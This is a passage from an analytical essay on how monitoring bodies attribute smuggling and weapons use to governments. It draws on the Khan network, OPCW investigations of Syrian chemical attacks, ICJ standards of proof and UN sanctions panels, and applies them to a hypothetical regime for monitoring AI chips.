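The match did not account for every particle, and in early 2006 the IAEA was still looking for the source of the low enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones. Arms Control Wonk recounts that inspectors also found particles enriched to 36 and 54 percent on vacuum equipment from Lavisan-Shian, a site that Iran had bulldozed before they could visit it, and that Iran again said the supplier had contaminated the equipment. That may have been true, but matching one set of particles to one set of parts does not show where other particles came from, so each new find needed its own comparison.

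The match helped Iran's case by making secret enrichment a less likely explanation for the highly enriched particles. It also confirmed that the parts had come from Pakistan, but it could not show who had sold them. The parts would have come from the same stock, with the same uranium on them, whether a scientist was selling his laboratory's old machines for money or the government was selling them as a matter of policy.

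### What Khan confessed and what Pakistan withheld

By the time of the match, the seller was already known to be Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had directed the government laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He and a group of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The dealings with Iran began with an offer in 1987, and Iran showed the IAEA a document about that offer in January 2005. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments diverted a ship taking centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya soon gave up its nuclear programme and told inspectors what it had bought.

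On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. He took full responsibility, saying that no government official had authorized the sales and that his subordinates had acted in good faith on his instructions. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and announced that Pakistan would not give the IAEA any documents or allow an independent investigation. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest for five years and never let foreign investigators question him in person, although it passed on answers to some of their questions.

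Khan's confession is weak evidence that the government was innocent, because a man in custody who hopes for a pardon has a strong motive to say what the government wants to hear. He withdrew it in 2008, telling reporters that he had been a scapegoat and that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. The government denied this, and Khan was by then trying to restore his reputation, so his later account isn't much more reliable than the confession.

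Circumstantial evidence also suggests that officials knew. The army guarded Khan's laboratory, so it would have been hard to take complete centrifuges out and load them onto an aircraft unnoticed. In the 1990s Pakistan was buying missile technology from North Korea, which gave the state a motive to offer centrifuges in exchange, though it says it paid in cash. Musharraf wrote in his memoirs that he had become suspicious of Khan's contacts with the North Koreans, and he removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001.

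The sales to Libya look much more like private business. Many of the parts came from workshops outside Pakistan, including a factory in Malaysia, and passed through Dubai. Deliveries continued for about two years after Khan lost his laboratory, so by then the network could evidently operate without it. The middlemen made a lot of money, and it is hard to see what Pakistan would have gained from a Libyan bomb. To build its own enrichment plant with the help of smuggling, Pakistan had also given Khan unusual freedom, with large sums of money, secrecy and very little auditing. He could have used the same suppliers for his own business without many officials noticing.

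The answer may therefore differ by customer, with officials most likely to have known about the dealings with North Korea and least likely to have known about those with Libya. A single finding about "the Khan network" would hide these differences.

The claim that Khan acted alone may have been a weaker legal defense than it sounded. He held public office, so his sales might have counted as Pakistan's acts even if he had disobeyed orders. An accuser would have had more trouble identifying an obligation that Pakistan had breached. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the UN Security Council did not require all states to control such exports until April 2004, two months after Khan's confession.

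In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, the IAEA's director general reported good progress on the particles "with the active cooperation of Pakistan". The help was real, but Pakistan risked little by giving it, because Khan had already admitted to the sales and the parts could not reveal much about Pakistan that the world didn't know. Khan's testimony and the laboratory's records might have revealed who approved the shipments, and Pakistan withheld both. A government hiding its own involvement would have done this, but so would one that was only protecting its nuclear weapons secrets, so the refusal doesn't settle the matter either.

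### Sarin from a government stockpile

In Syria, investigators began with a similar match but also had evidence of how the material had been used. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, and declared a stockpile that other states then destroyed. Reports of chemical attacks continued. The fact-finding mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance with the convention, could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to say who had used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify those responsible.

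On 4 April 2017, sarin poisoned many people in Khan Shaykhun, a town outside the government's control. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) lists eight ways this could have happened, including some that governments had suggested. Investigators pursued two in depth: that an aircraft had dropped a sarin bomb, and that someone on the ground had set off an improvised device.

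The sarin was binary, meaning it was made by mixing two ingredients, one of which is a chemical called DF. Impurities left by manufacturing can serve as markers that link a sample to a particular stock. A laboratory study found that the DF had most likely come from Syria's original stockpile. An initial review of earlier sarin attacks in Syria also found some of the same markers, though the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism thought this needed more study.

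The investigators warned that their finding related only to the origin of the DF, "not to those responsible for the dissemination of sarin". Rebels might have stolen or captured DF from the government, and the markers would have been identical. Anyone tracing chips should include the same kind of warning.

Theft would not, however, explain an attack from the air, because the rebels had no air force. Experts concluded that a heavy object traveling at high speed had most likely made the crater from which the sarin spread. The fragments in it came from a thin-walled munition 300 to 500 millimeters across, probably an aerial bomb. The experts could not completely rule out an improvised device, but one would have done more damage to the surroundings, and no witness had seen anyone plant or detonate one. A Syrian military aircraft had been very close by between 6:30 and 7:00 that morning, when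 the sarin was released.

Syria's statements conflicted. An air force representative told investigators that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day, and the flight records mentioned no such attack. But within days of the attack, the government had publicly said that its aircraft bombed the town with conventional weapons around noon. Authentic video showed four plumes of smoke over the town before seven in the morning. The records therefore could not clear the air force, since either they or the government's public account was wrong.

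The Joint Investigative Mechanism said it was confident that Syria was responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, objected among other things that the team had not visited the town or taken samples at the airbase. The team had good reasons for not visiting the town, since somebody had filled the crater with concrete and a group that the UN lists as terrorist controlled the area. Its reason for not taking samples at the airbase is less convincing. It had sent people there to check the logbooks, but took no samples because it saw little chance of finding traces of a single chemical bomb at a base of that size. Finding traces would have been very strong evidence, even though finding none would have meant little. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, which ended in November 2017.

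The team also held a non-state group responsible when the evidence pointed to one. In September 2016, mortar shells containing sulfur mustard, a blistering agent, hit the village of Umm Hawsh. The shells could fly only one or two kilometers, so only the Islamic State group and the Kurdish-led forces it was fighting were close enough to have fired them, and the shells had come from the direction of the Islamic State's positions. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* lists four attacks that the team attributed to Syria's government and two to a non-state actor. That record makes it harder to argue that the team had decided on its culprit in advance.

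### Could somebody have staged the Douma attack?

In June 2018, OPCW members voted to have the organization itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team. The team's first report, in 2020, dealt with three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Al-Bab (2020) quotes its detailed findings. On 30 March, for example, an Su-22 from the 50th Brigade of the air force's 22nd Air Division took off from Shayrat airbase and dropped an M4000 bomb filled with sarin, affecting at least 60 people. Five days earlier, a helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of a hospital.

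Chlorine is harder to trace than sarin, and in that respect it is more like an AI chip. It has many legitimate uses, suppliers sell it in ordinary industrial cylinders, and rebels can get it without any government losing control of a stockpile. A finding about a chlorine attack therefore has to rest mostly on how the attacker delivered the gas.

The team's best documented case is Douma, a rebel-held city near Damascus, where two yellow gas cylinders hit two apartment buildings on the evening of 7 April 2018. The gas killed 43 people in one of the buildings. Syria and Russia said that armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organization, had staged the incident with Western support. They also argued that the Syrian government had no military or political reason to carry out a chemical attack.

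OPCW (2023) broke the staging claim down into specific acts that someone would have had to carry out. The stagers might have splashed household bleach, brought in the bodies of people killed elsewhere, placed the cylinders by hand over existing holes, or thrown them from a neighboring roof. The team then asked what traces each act would have left.

Bleach could not account for the data investigators had from 70 samples. Conifer wood from both buildings contained the same two chlorinated compounds, which form when chlorine gas reacts with the wood. Samples from near one cylinder contained heavily chlorinated compounds, and samples from the street below contained lightly chlorinated ones, as they would if gas had spread from the cylinder. Anyone staging the scene would have had to reproduce this pattern without knowing where inspectors would take samples two weeks later. They would also have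 needed to know how the two compounds form in conifer wood, on which there was no scientific literature at the time.

The bodies did not fit the claim either. Videos showed none of the wounds that bombs or beatings leave. Rigor mortis indicated that the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours before rescuers carried them out in the early hours of the next morning.

The damage to the cylinders required a long fall. From almost 80,000 simulated trajectories, the experts calculated that one cylinder had fallen at least 175 meters and the other at least 140, both far more than the height of a neighboring building. The second cylinder landed flat and with little forward speed, which ruled out an airplane and suggested that somebody pushed it out of the back of a helicopter.

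Skeptics had focused on this second cylinder, which was found on a bed under a hole they said was too small for it. The team measured the cylinder with its metal frame and found that it would have fit through the hole. Its ballistics expert found that the cylinder could then have bounced off the floor and onto the bed. This is a fair reply to the claim that the cylinder couldn't have ended up there, though it doesn't show that the bounce was likely.

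Russia's most technical objection was that Syrian helicopters flew no lower than 2,000 meters over towns, to avoid being shot down, whereas the damage to the second cylinder implied a drop from less than 1,000 meters. This was awkward for the OPCW investigators, who had suggested in their own first report that helicopters could reduce this danger in daytime by flying at about 4,000 meters. They replied that the Douma helicopters had flown after sunset and that an antiaircraft system the rebels had once captured was no longer in use. Flight data would have tested the point directly, but neither Syria nor Russia supplied any.

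Russia also argued that the 2018 vote had exceeded the OPCW's powers, and gave this as its reason for not answering the team's request for evidence. Syria called the team's second report, on a chlorine attack in the town of Saraqib, "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Neither response contained anything that investigators could check.

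Syria's conduct also fits badly with its claim that terrorists used chlorine to frame the government. If they had, the government had every reason to investigate them and publish the results. In May 2018 Syria told the OPCW that it had put the two cylinders in a secure place for such an investigation. It never shared any results, and in July 2021 it told the OPCW that the cylinders no longer existed.

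### Orders, or officers acting alone?

Ruling out staging left the possibility that somebody in the Syrian military had acted without permission. The team had planned for this by asking, for each of its scenarios, whether the operation was organized through a chain of command or by "rogue" units or individuals.

The team could identify the base with some confidence. Five Mi-8/17 helicopters, the right type, took off from Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:40, and observers saw five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces were flying over the city. Russia used the same type of helicopter, and the team had weaker grounds for attributing the flights to Syria rather than Russia. It had no conclusive information that anyone but the Syrian air force was operating the helicopters over Douma, and it had linked Syrian helicopters to similar cylinders before.

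The Tiger Forces, an elite unit under Brigadier-General Souheil al-Hasan, controlled seven such helicopters at Dumayr. At least two sources told the team that the general had asked for chlorine munitions that evening and that the head of air force intelligence had passed on the request. This would have been the most direct evidence of an ordered attack, but the team could not corroborate it well enough and did not rely on it. The team was equally cautious about the transcript of an alleged radio call from the helicopter, partly because the times did not match.

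The investigators concluded that orders would have been necessary but could not establish who had given them. They also wrote that they had obtained no information pointing to rogue units. That is weak evidence by itself, because Syria had refused them access to the site and had not answered their questions, so they were unlikely to have obtained such information even if it existed.

The repeated use of chlorine is better evidence of a government programme. The team connected Syrian helicopters to similar cylinders in Ltamenah in March 2017 and in Saraqib in February 2018, and had information that the Tiger Forces had requested chlorine both times. An insubordinate crew might drop chlorine once, but if these crews had been disobeying orders for a year, somebody should have stopped them. The team also had information that the high command had by then delegated the use of chlorine to field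 commanders. Delegation would explain why investigators found no order from the top for this attack, and the decision to delegate was itself made by the high command.

The gap in the chain of command would matter a great deal in a criminal trial of the general, but it matters little for state responsibility because an air force is a state organ. The OPCW team also pointed out that a state is responsible if it fails to investigate and prosecute chemical attacks by private groups on its territory. Syria would therefore have borne some responsibility even if its own account had been true.

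### What inspectors have learned since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, and the new authorities began letting inspectors in. Syria remained bound by its obligations after the change of government, and the OPCW has continued to hold the country to them.

The identification team published its fifth report in January 2026, on a chlorine attack in Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The team identified 35 people injured in the attack and again found the Syrian air force responsible, according to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service. Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026) reports that Syria had cooperated with the team for the first time. Two months later the OPCW (2026) corrected the report by adding a note to a table of markings found on cylinders, saying that manufacturers intend such cylinders for many uses, presumably so that readers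 would not blame a company whose name appeared on one.

The most important discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites that Assad's government had never declared, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, puts the number at more than 70 and also reports ingredients for sarin, as well as hexamine, a stabilizer that investigators had treated as a signature of Syrian government sarin. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013.

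Assad's government had always maintained that it gave up all its chemical weapons after joining the convention, which made it easier to say that somebody else must have used sarin in 2017. These finds make that defense very hard to sustain. Syria's new rulers have an interest in making their predecessors look guilty, but OPCW inspectors were there when the munitions turned up. Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud, which seems right because a government would not forget dozens of bombs at several sites.

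A hidden stockpile proves that a declaration was false, but not who dropped a particular bomb. Records may show who did. Syria has handed over about 100,000 documents on the old program, according to the Syrian state news agency (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). If they include an order for the Douma attack, that order will show what the OPCW team could only infer. The OPCW also has information on more than 100 sites that may have been part of the program, besides the 26 that Syria declared, but by May its inspectors had visited just over 20 locations.

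There may also have been a theft in the new period. Syria had reported 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, but they had disappeared by the time inspectors visited the area in January 2026. The army opened an investigation and told the OPCW about it. If somebody used one of those cylinders in an attack, inspectors would have to take theft seriously as an explanation, because the government had reported the loss beforehand. A claim of theft is much less credible if a government first makes it after investigators have traced the weapon to its stocks.

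### Giving the rogue explanation a fair test

The Douma investigation suggests a method a monitoring body could use for chips. The body should write down the rogue-actor explanation early, in its most plausible form and preferably with the accused government's help. It should then work out what else would have to be true if the explanation were correct, and look for evidence it cannot account for.

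Evidence helps only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. The uranium on the centrifuge parts was about equally likely whether Khan had acted alone or on orders, so someone who had seen an even chance of official involvement should still have seen an even chance afterward, however good the laboratory work was. The marks of a 140-meter fall were quite likely if a helicopter had dropped the cylinder, and very unlikely if rebels had carried it up the stairs. A monitoring body with a limited budget should spend it on evidence that separates the explanations in this way, even if that evidence is less exact.

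Suppose smuggled servers turn up in a government laboratory, and the ministry says the director bought them without its approval. If so, he would have had to hide the purchase from his auditors, and the money should have come from outside the approved budget or under a false description. Nobody above him should have planned for the servers before they arrived, and the ministry should have reacted with some alarm when it found out. The ministry's explanation becomes less plausible if inspectors find that it ordered an extra power line for the server room three months before the delivery. It becomes much more plausible if they find fake invoices for laboratory glassware and an auditor whom the director had deceived, and inspectors should have to report that result too.

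The director's defenders can adjust the story, for example by saying that a friend in the ministry arranged the power line as a favor. Any one adjustment may well be true, and the monitoring body should check it. But each one adds another accomplice with public powers, just as the claim that the Douma attack was staged required people who could plant chemical traces that no chemist had yet described. If the director needed the ministry's engineers, the customs service and the state bank, then several parts of the government were involved, whether or not a minister signed anything.

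## How sure must a monitoring body be before it blames a government?

Evidence can make a government's involvement more likely without making it certain, so a monitoring body needs a standard of proof, which is a rule for how sure it must be before it states a conclusion. If the standard is too low, the body will sometimes blame a government for what private smugglers did, and if it is too high, the body will never blame a government that hides its involvement well.

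### The standards in use

UN panels of experts have no fixed standard. Their main guidance is a 2006 report by a Security Council working group on sanctions (S/2006/997). The working group asked panels to rely on verified documents and their experts' own observations wherever possible. The Libya panel followed this guidance and looked for several independent sources when it could not inspect something in person.

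A panel could follow all of these rules about the quality of evidence and still be only 60 percent sure. The rules are also not binding. In *Resolution 1732* (2006), the United Nations Security Council took note of the report "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to do the same. Panels have therefore set their own thresholds. The Angola panel, for example, required two further credible sources before naming a political leader. The *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, a consultation on how the UN runs its sanctions, reports that some panel representatives wanted clear public standards of evidence, partly because governments are more willing to share information with a panel if they trust its methods.

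Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to decide its genocide case against Serbia on the balance of probabilities, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. It argued that a breach of a treaty is not a criminal matter. Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ICJ (2007) held that charges of exceptional gravity require "fully conclusive" evidence, both that the acts happened and that they are attributable to the state. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". In other kinds of cases, the Court's requirements are more flexible and depend on the context, as Bills describes in a thesis on how the Court handles proof.

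The standard of proof for chip smuggling is unclear. Helping a few hundred servers through customs is far less serious than genocide, so a court might well accept less than fully conclusive proof of it. Accusing a government of secretly assembling computing capacity for a prohibited training run would be much more serious. States could avoid a dispute over the standard by writing one into their agreement.

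The OPCW's investigators in Syria used "reasonable grounds to believe", which they describe as the usual standard of international fact-finding bodies. It requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. On paper, this is weaker than the ICJ's standard. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could issue an international arrest warrant on reasonable grounds, and in the Bosnia case the ICJ gave such decisions no weight because they were not definitive findings. The ICJ also mentioned the tribunal's trial of Momčilo Krajišnik. Halfway through, the judges refused to dismiss the genocide charge because the evidence could have supported a conviction, but after hearing all the evidence they acquitted him of genocide.

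But findings based on "reasonable grounds" can involve very different amounts of investigation. A judge who issues a warrant generally hears only the prosecution. The OPCW team spent 21 months on a single chlorine attack in Kafr Zeita, reviewed more than 15,600 files, tested several rival explanations, and wrote that it could not identify any other plausible explanation. That is a much stronger claim than its standard required. A government that dismisses such a report because it rests only on "reasonable grounds" is objecting to the name of the standard without addressing the evidence.

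The Court also has useful rules for weighing individual sources. It is cautious about evidence prepared specially for the case and about material from a single source. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and pays particular attention to admissions against a party's own interest. In a chip case, a customs entry from March would therefore count for more than a reseller's explanation in October, and an intelligence dossier compiled by a rival government to support its accusation would deserve some suspicion.

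### Three findings and one that repeats another

A monitoring body can combine separate pieces of evidence by calculating a likelihood ratio for each finding, which is the probability of making that finding if the government was involved, divided by the probability of making it if the government was not. The uranium on Khan's centrifuge parts had a ratio of about 1, because inspectors were about as likely to find it whether or not he had acted on orders. The numbers that follow are invented.

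Suppose the body starts at odds of 1 to 3 that the transit state's government was involved, which is a 25 percent chance. It then makes three findings:

- Customs cleared five of the reseller's crates without opening any of them. This would happen in 60 percent of cases with government involvement and 15 percent of cases without it, so the ratio is 4.
- A former port employee says that a ministry official ordered the clearances. At 30 percent against 10 percent, the ratio is 3.
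- A state bank lent the reseller the purchase price. At 40 percent against 20 percent, the ratio is 2.

If the findings are independent, the body can multiply their ratios to get 24. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 3 by 24 gives odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent.

Now suppose that the port employee never heard any order, but saw the same customs records and assumed that somebody had given one. His statement repeats the customs evidence, so it should not be counted separately. The remaining ratios multiply to 8, which makes the odds 8 to 3 and the probability 73 percent. An investigator can easily count the same evidence twice, because three newspapers, two intelligence services and a witness may all be repeating one original report. Partial overlap is more common than pure repetition. If the employee's statement only partly overlapped with the customs records, its ratio should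 be between 1 and 3.

The result also depends on where the body starts:

| Starting odds | All three findings independent | Employee repeats the customs records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 55% | 29% |
| 1 to 3 | 89% | 73% |
| 1 to 1 | 96% | 89% |

A state that distrusts the transit government might start at even odds that the government was involved, while an ally of that government might start at 1 to 20. The two states could agree about every piece of evidence and still reach different conclusions. The monitoring body should base its starting odds on how often governments turned out to be involved in similar earlier cases, not on the accused government's reputation. It could also publish how strong it considers the evidence, so that states with different starting odds can see what should change their minds.

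The customs evidence alone would meet the balance-of-probabilities standard, since it brings the odds to 4 to 3, or 57 percent. The ICJ has not put a number on "fully conclusive". If the phrase meant 99 percent, a body starting at odds of 1 to 3 would need a combined likelihood ratio of 297, about twelve times the ratio for all three findings together.

Nobody could measure these ratios precisely in a real investigation, and a published figure of 89 percent would look far more scientific than it was. The calculation is still worth doing privately, because it makes investigators ask how often an innocent government would produce the same evidence, and it exposes double counting.

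### When the accused state holds the evidence

A government usually holds the direct proof of what it knew. The ICJ faced this problem in *Corfu Channel*, the case about mines in Albanian waters, and reached opposite results on two claims about the same minefield.

The United Kingdom first argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A naval officer named Kovacic testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers, which left port about four days before the explosions and returned a few days after them. The ICJ (1949) sent experts to the port and found that this evidence was not decisive proof. It also found that Yugoslavia's treaty of friendship with Albania did not show that either country had taken part in a crime. The court held that the evidence did not reach the certainty required for such an exceptionally grave charge.

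The United Kingdom also argued that Albania must at least have known about the mines. Here the Court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", because a state's exclusive control over its territory often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof. But the inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt, and Albania did not have to prove its innocence.

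The Court then inferred Albania's knowledge from separate facts. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired on foreign ships there. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours, and part of their route lay within about 500 meters of the coast. When the Court's experts sent out a small, blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night, observers at a lookout post heard it from 1,800 meters away and saw it at 570. Albania later protested strongly about the British ships that came to clear the mines, but not about the mines themselves, and it opened no inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission immediately. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. It held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, so the evidence did not persuade every judge.

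A monitoring body could use the same method on a host state that claims not to have noticed a smuggled cluster drawing 50 megawatts. It could find out who had to approve the grid connection, what the applicant had to declare, and whether an ordinary official doing the job properly would have realized what the building was for.

However, the inference about Albania was possible because Albania was vigilant. A government with no lookout posts could have claimed ignorance more plausibly, so relying on this inference alone would reward states for not looking. An agreement that requires governments to monitor large data centers would close most of this gap. A state that carried out the monitoring would probably know about the cluster, and failing to monitor would itself be a breach.

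*Corfu Channel* also concerned how investigators may collect evidence. The ICJ's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, a summary of the judgment, says that the British navy swept the channel after Albania had refused permission, and that Britain argued it had to secure the mines before somebody removed them. The Court unanimously held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, although it regarded Albania's own failures as extenuating. Yet it relied on those mines to determine what had caused the explosions. By analogy, photographs that an intelligence service took after breaking into a foreign data center might be usable, but the state that ordered the break-in would itself have breached international law.

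### What silence is worth

Under *Corfu Channel*, a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory. It cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, and up to a point it must say how it has used its means of finding out. But a poor answer does not shift the burden of proof.

In the Bosnia case, the Court was very cautious about drawing conclusions from a government's refusal to disclose evidence. Serbia had blacked out parts of the records of its Supreme Defence Council, calling them military secrets. Bosnia asked the Court to obtain complete copies, and argued that because of the refusal Serbia should have to disprove that the killings were attributable to it. The Court did neither, pointing out that Bosnia had extensive evidence from other sources. It said only that it had noted the suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions. That was arguably too lenient, because the missing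 passages could have shown what Belgrade had decided, which was the point on which Bosnia's main claim failed.

Refusing access can also destroy evidence for good. Assad's government kept the OPCW's identification team out of Syria. By the time a new government let the team in, more than eight years had passed since the attack on Kafr Zeita, and the team judged that a visit to the site would offer little. It listed the earlier refusals as an obstacle to its work, but it did not treat them as proof of guilt and still tested Syria's public explanations.

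The likelihood ratio helps to show how much a refusal should count. If 90 percent of guilty governments ignore a trace request and 60 percent of innocent ones do too, silence has a ratio of 1.5. It would raise the odds of guilt from 1:3 to 1:2, which is hardly worth mentioning in a report. Suppose an agreement sets a deadline for answering, and only 5 percent of innocent governments miss it, while 90 percent of guilty ones still do. The ratio becomes 18, and the same silence raises the odds from 1:3 to 6:1. So a duty to answer makes silence a separate breach and also makes it stronger evidence of guilt, provided that innocent governments really do comply. These figures are invented, and 5 percent is probably too low, because some innocent governments will refuse to answer to protect military secrets. If 20 percent do, the ratio falls to 4.5.

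Serbia committed a separate breach of this kind when it violated the Genocide Convention by failing to cooperate fully with the Yugoslavia tribunal, according to the ICJ's press release on the Bosnia judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007).

A monitoring body can count a government's silence against it only if the government had a proper chance to respond. *Playing Fair With Sanctions* proposes that UN investigators consider evidence in the accused party's favor from the moment they decide to open an inquiry, and ensure a right of reply during it. The *Compendium* records mixed views on whether panels should have to offer a reply to the people and companies they name. Those that a panel named but did not put on a sanctions list had no recourse, even though being named could get them added to commercial databases that screen for money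 laundering. A small reseller might lose its bank account this way because a smuggler had forged its invoice.

The main argument against an early right of reply is that a guilty government will use the warning to move the servers. To preserve the evidence, the body can first copy the serial numbers, photograph the racks and secure the customs records, then send the government its draft findings with enough time to answer. An innocent government may settle the matter with one document, such as a theft report it filed with the police months earlier.

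### Should harsher responses need more proof?

How sure the body should be depends on how much harm its mistakes would do. A false accusation may lead to sanctions on people who did nothing wrong, drive a cooperative government out of the agreement, and make the body's next accusation less credible. If the body misses a violation, the smuggling continues, the government acquires computing capacity it promised not to have, and other states may conclude that compliance is not worthwhile.

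Let *p* be the probability that the government was involved, *F* the harm from a false accusation and *M* the harm from a missed violation. The expected harm from accusing is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected harm from not accusing is *p* × *M*. Accusing is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a false accusation is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent, and the 89 percent from the worked example falls just short. If a missed violation is four times as bad, the threshold is 20 percent.

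This supports requiring stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm to an innocent government. Asking for an explanation would do very little harm, so modest evidence should be enough. A public finding of involvement would do more, and cutting the country off from AI chips would do more still.

A monitoring body has good reasons not to apply the scale too mechanically. The gravest violations also do the most harm when missed, so *F* and *M* may rise together and leave the threshold where it was. The ICJ mostly judges past events, whereas a monitoring body may be looking at a training run that will finish in two months, before fully conclusive evidence could arrive. A very high standard also gives governments a reason to destroy records. Finally, the body cannot control how others use a published finding. It might state a cautious conclusion to justify more inspections, and a government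 might cite that conclusion the next day in support of sanctions.

Whether a measure can be reversed seems to matter at least as much as how harsh it is. Suspending deliveries for 60 days while inspectors check a warehouse is fairly harsh, but states can undo most of the harm if the suspicion proves wrong. Such a suspension could reasonably require less proof than a milder but permanent measure.

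A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may take to induce a state that has broken its obligations to comply. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk. Suppose an exporting state has promised by treaty to supply a transit state with 50,000 accelerators a year, and stops because it believes the transit government is running a smuggling network. The suspension may be a lawful countermeasure if that belief is correct, but otherwise the exporting state has broken its own promise, even if it acted in good faith. If the probability that the belief is correct were 89 percent, the exporting state would be running a one-in-nine chance of being the lawbreaker.

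The Commission's articles add other limits. The injured state must usually first call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. These limits do not apply to unfriendly acts that are already lawful. A state that never promised to sell chips can generally stop selling them on mere suspicion, so the exporting states with the most leverage may need less proof than others.

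### Findings, decisions and a veto

The OPCW's identification team establishes facts, such as which air force dropped a cylinder. The organization's member states, not the team, make any final finding that a state violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. This separation protects the investigators from having to consider whether a finding would upset a peace negotiation. UN panels work similarly, since the Security Council decides what to do about their reports.

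But the politicians also decide whether the investigators keep their jobs. The panel of experts on North Korea dated from 2009 and had eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate regularly and had always done so unanimously. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the next renewal, while thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*.

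Russia's representative complained that the panel published biased information, analyzed newspaper headlines and studied poor-quality photographs. Stricter rules of evidence would have been a natural remedy for those complaints, but Russia mostly objected to the sanctions themselves. It called them detached from reality and, according to South Korea, had wanted to attach a one-year expiry date to all of them. The United States said Russia cast its veto because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid getting caught. Several governments were accusing Russia of buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Russia denied the accusations, but they clearly gave it an interest in the outcome.

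The veto removed the people who checked whether states obeyed the sanctions. It left the sanctions in place, as Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press, and did not refute any of the panel's findings. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) covers a human rights group's claim that banned coal and mineral exports have since recovered through a shipping network in China and Russia. The timing suggests, but does not show, that the end of the panel caused the recovery. An AI agreement could avoid this weakness by giving its monitoring body a permanent mandate, so that the body would continue unless a vote ended it.

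In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and several European states, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to replace the UN panel. The MSMT is not subject to a Russian veto, but it has less standing than the panel had. The panel included Chinese and Russian experts (38 North, *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring*, 2025). Their presence presumably made some reports more timid, but it also made the findings harder to dismiss as a Western campaign. The Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) describes working outside the UN as a legitimacy problem.

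MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) shows the strengths and weaknesses of this arrangement. Since 2017 the Security Council has prohibited states from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory, and states had to send existing workers home by 2019. The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are still working in at least 17 countries, most of them in China. The highest estimate is almost three times the lowest, but this hardly affects the legal point, because even 35,600 workers would mean that the prohibition is not working.

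The team also estimates that about 10,000 new workers arrived in China between January 2025 and January 2026. If the estimate is roughly right, the reasoning in *Corfu Channel* applies quite well. Border officials could miss one worker with a false visa, but it is hard to believe that 10,000 could enter a country with strict border controls without the authorities knowing.

The team also makes a stronger claim, that Russia's government created a student visa scheme to disguise workers as students. This requires evidence of what officials intended, as well as of who crossed the border. Yet MSMT expresses "high confidence" in its assertions as a whole. Its information comes from open sources and from its member governments, most of which are openly hostile to both Russia and North Korea, so outsiders often cannot check it. The team would be more persuasive if it stated and explained its confidence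 in each claim.

The MSMT's procedure for replies is better. It notified 35 countries before publishing and printed the answers that contained new, substantive information. After publication, North Korea called the team a "ghost group" backed by the United States, according to *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026). This attacked the team's standing but did not account for the workers.

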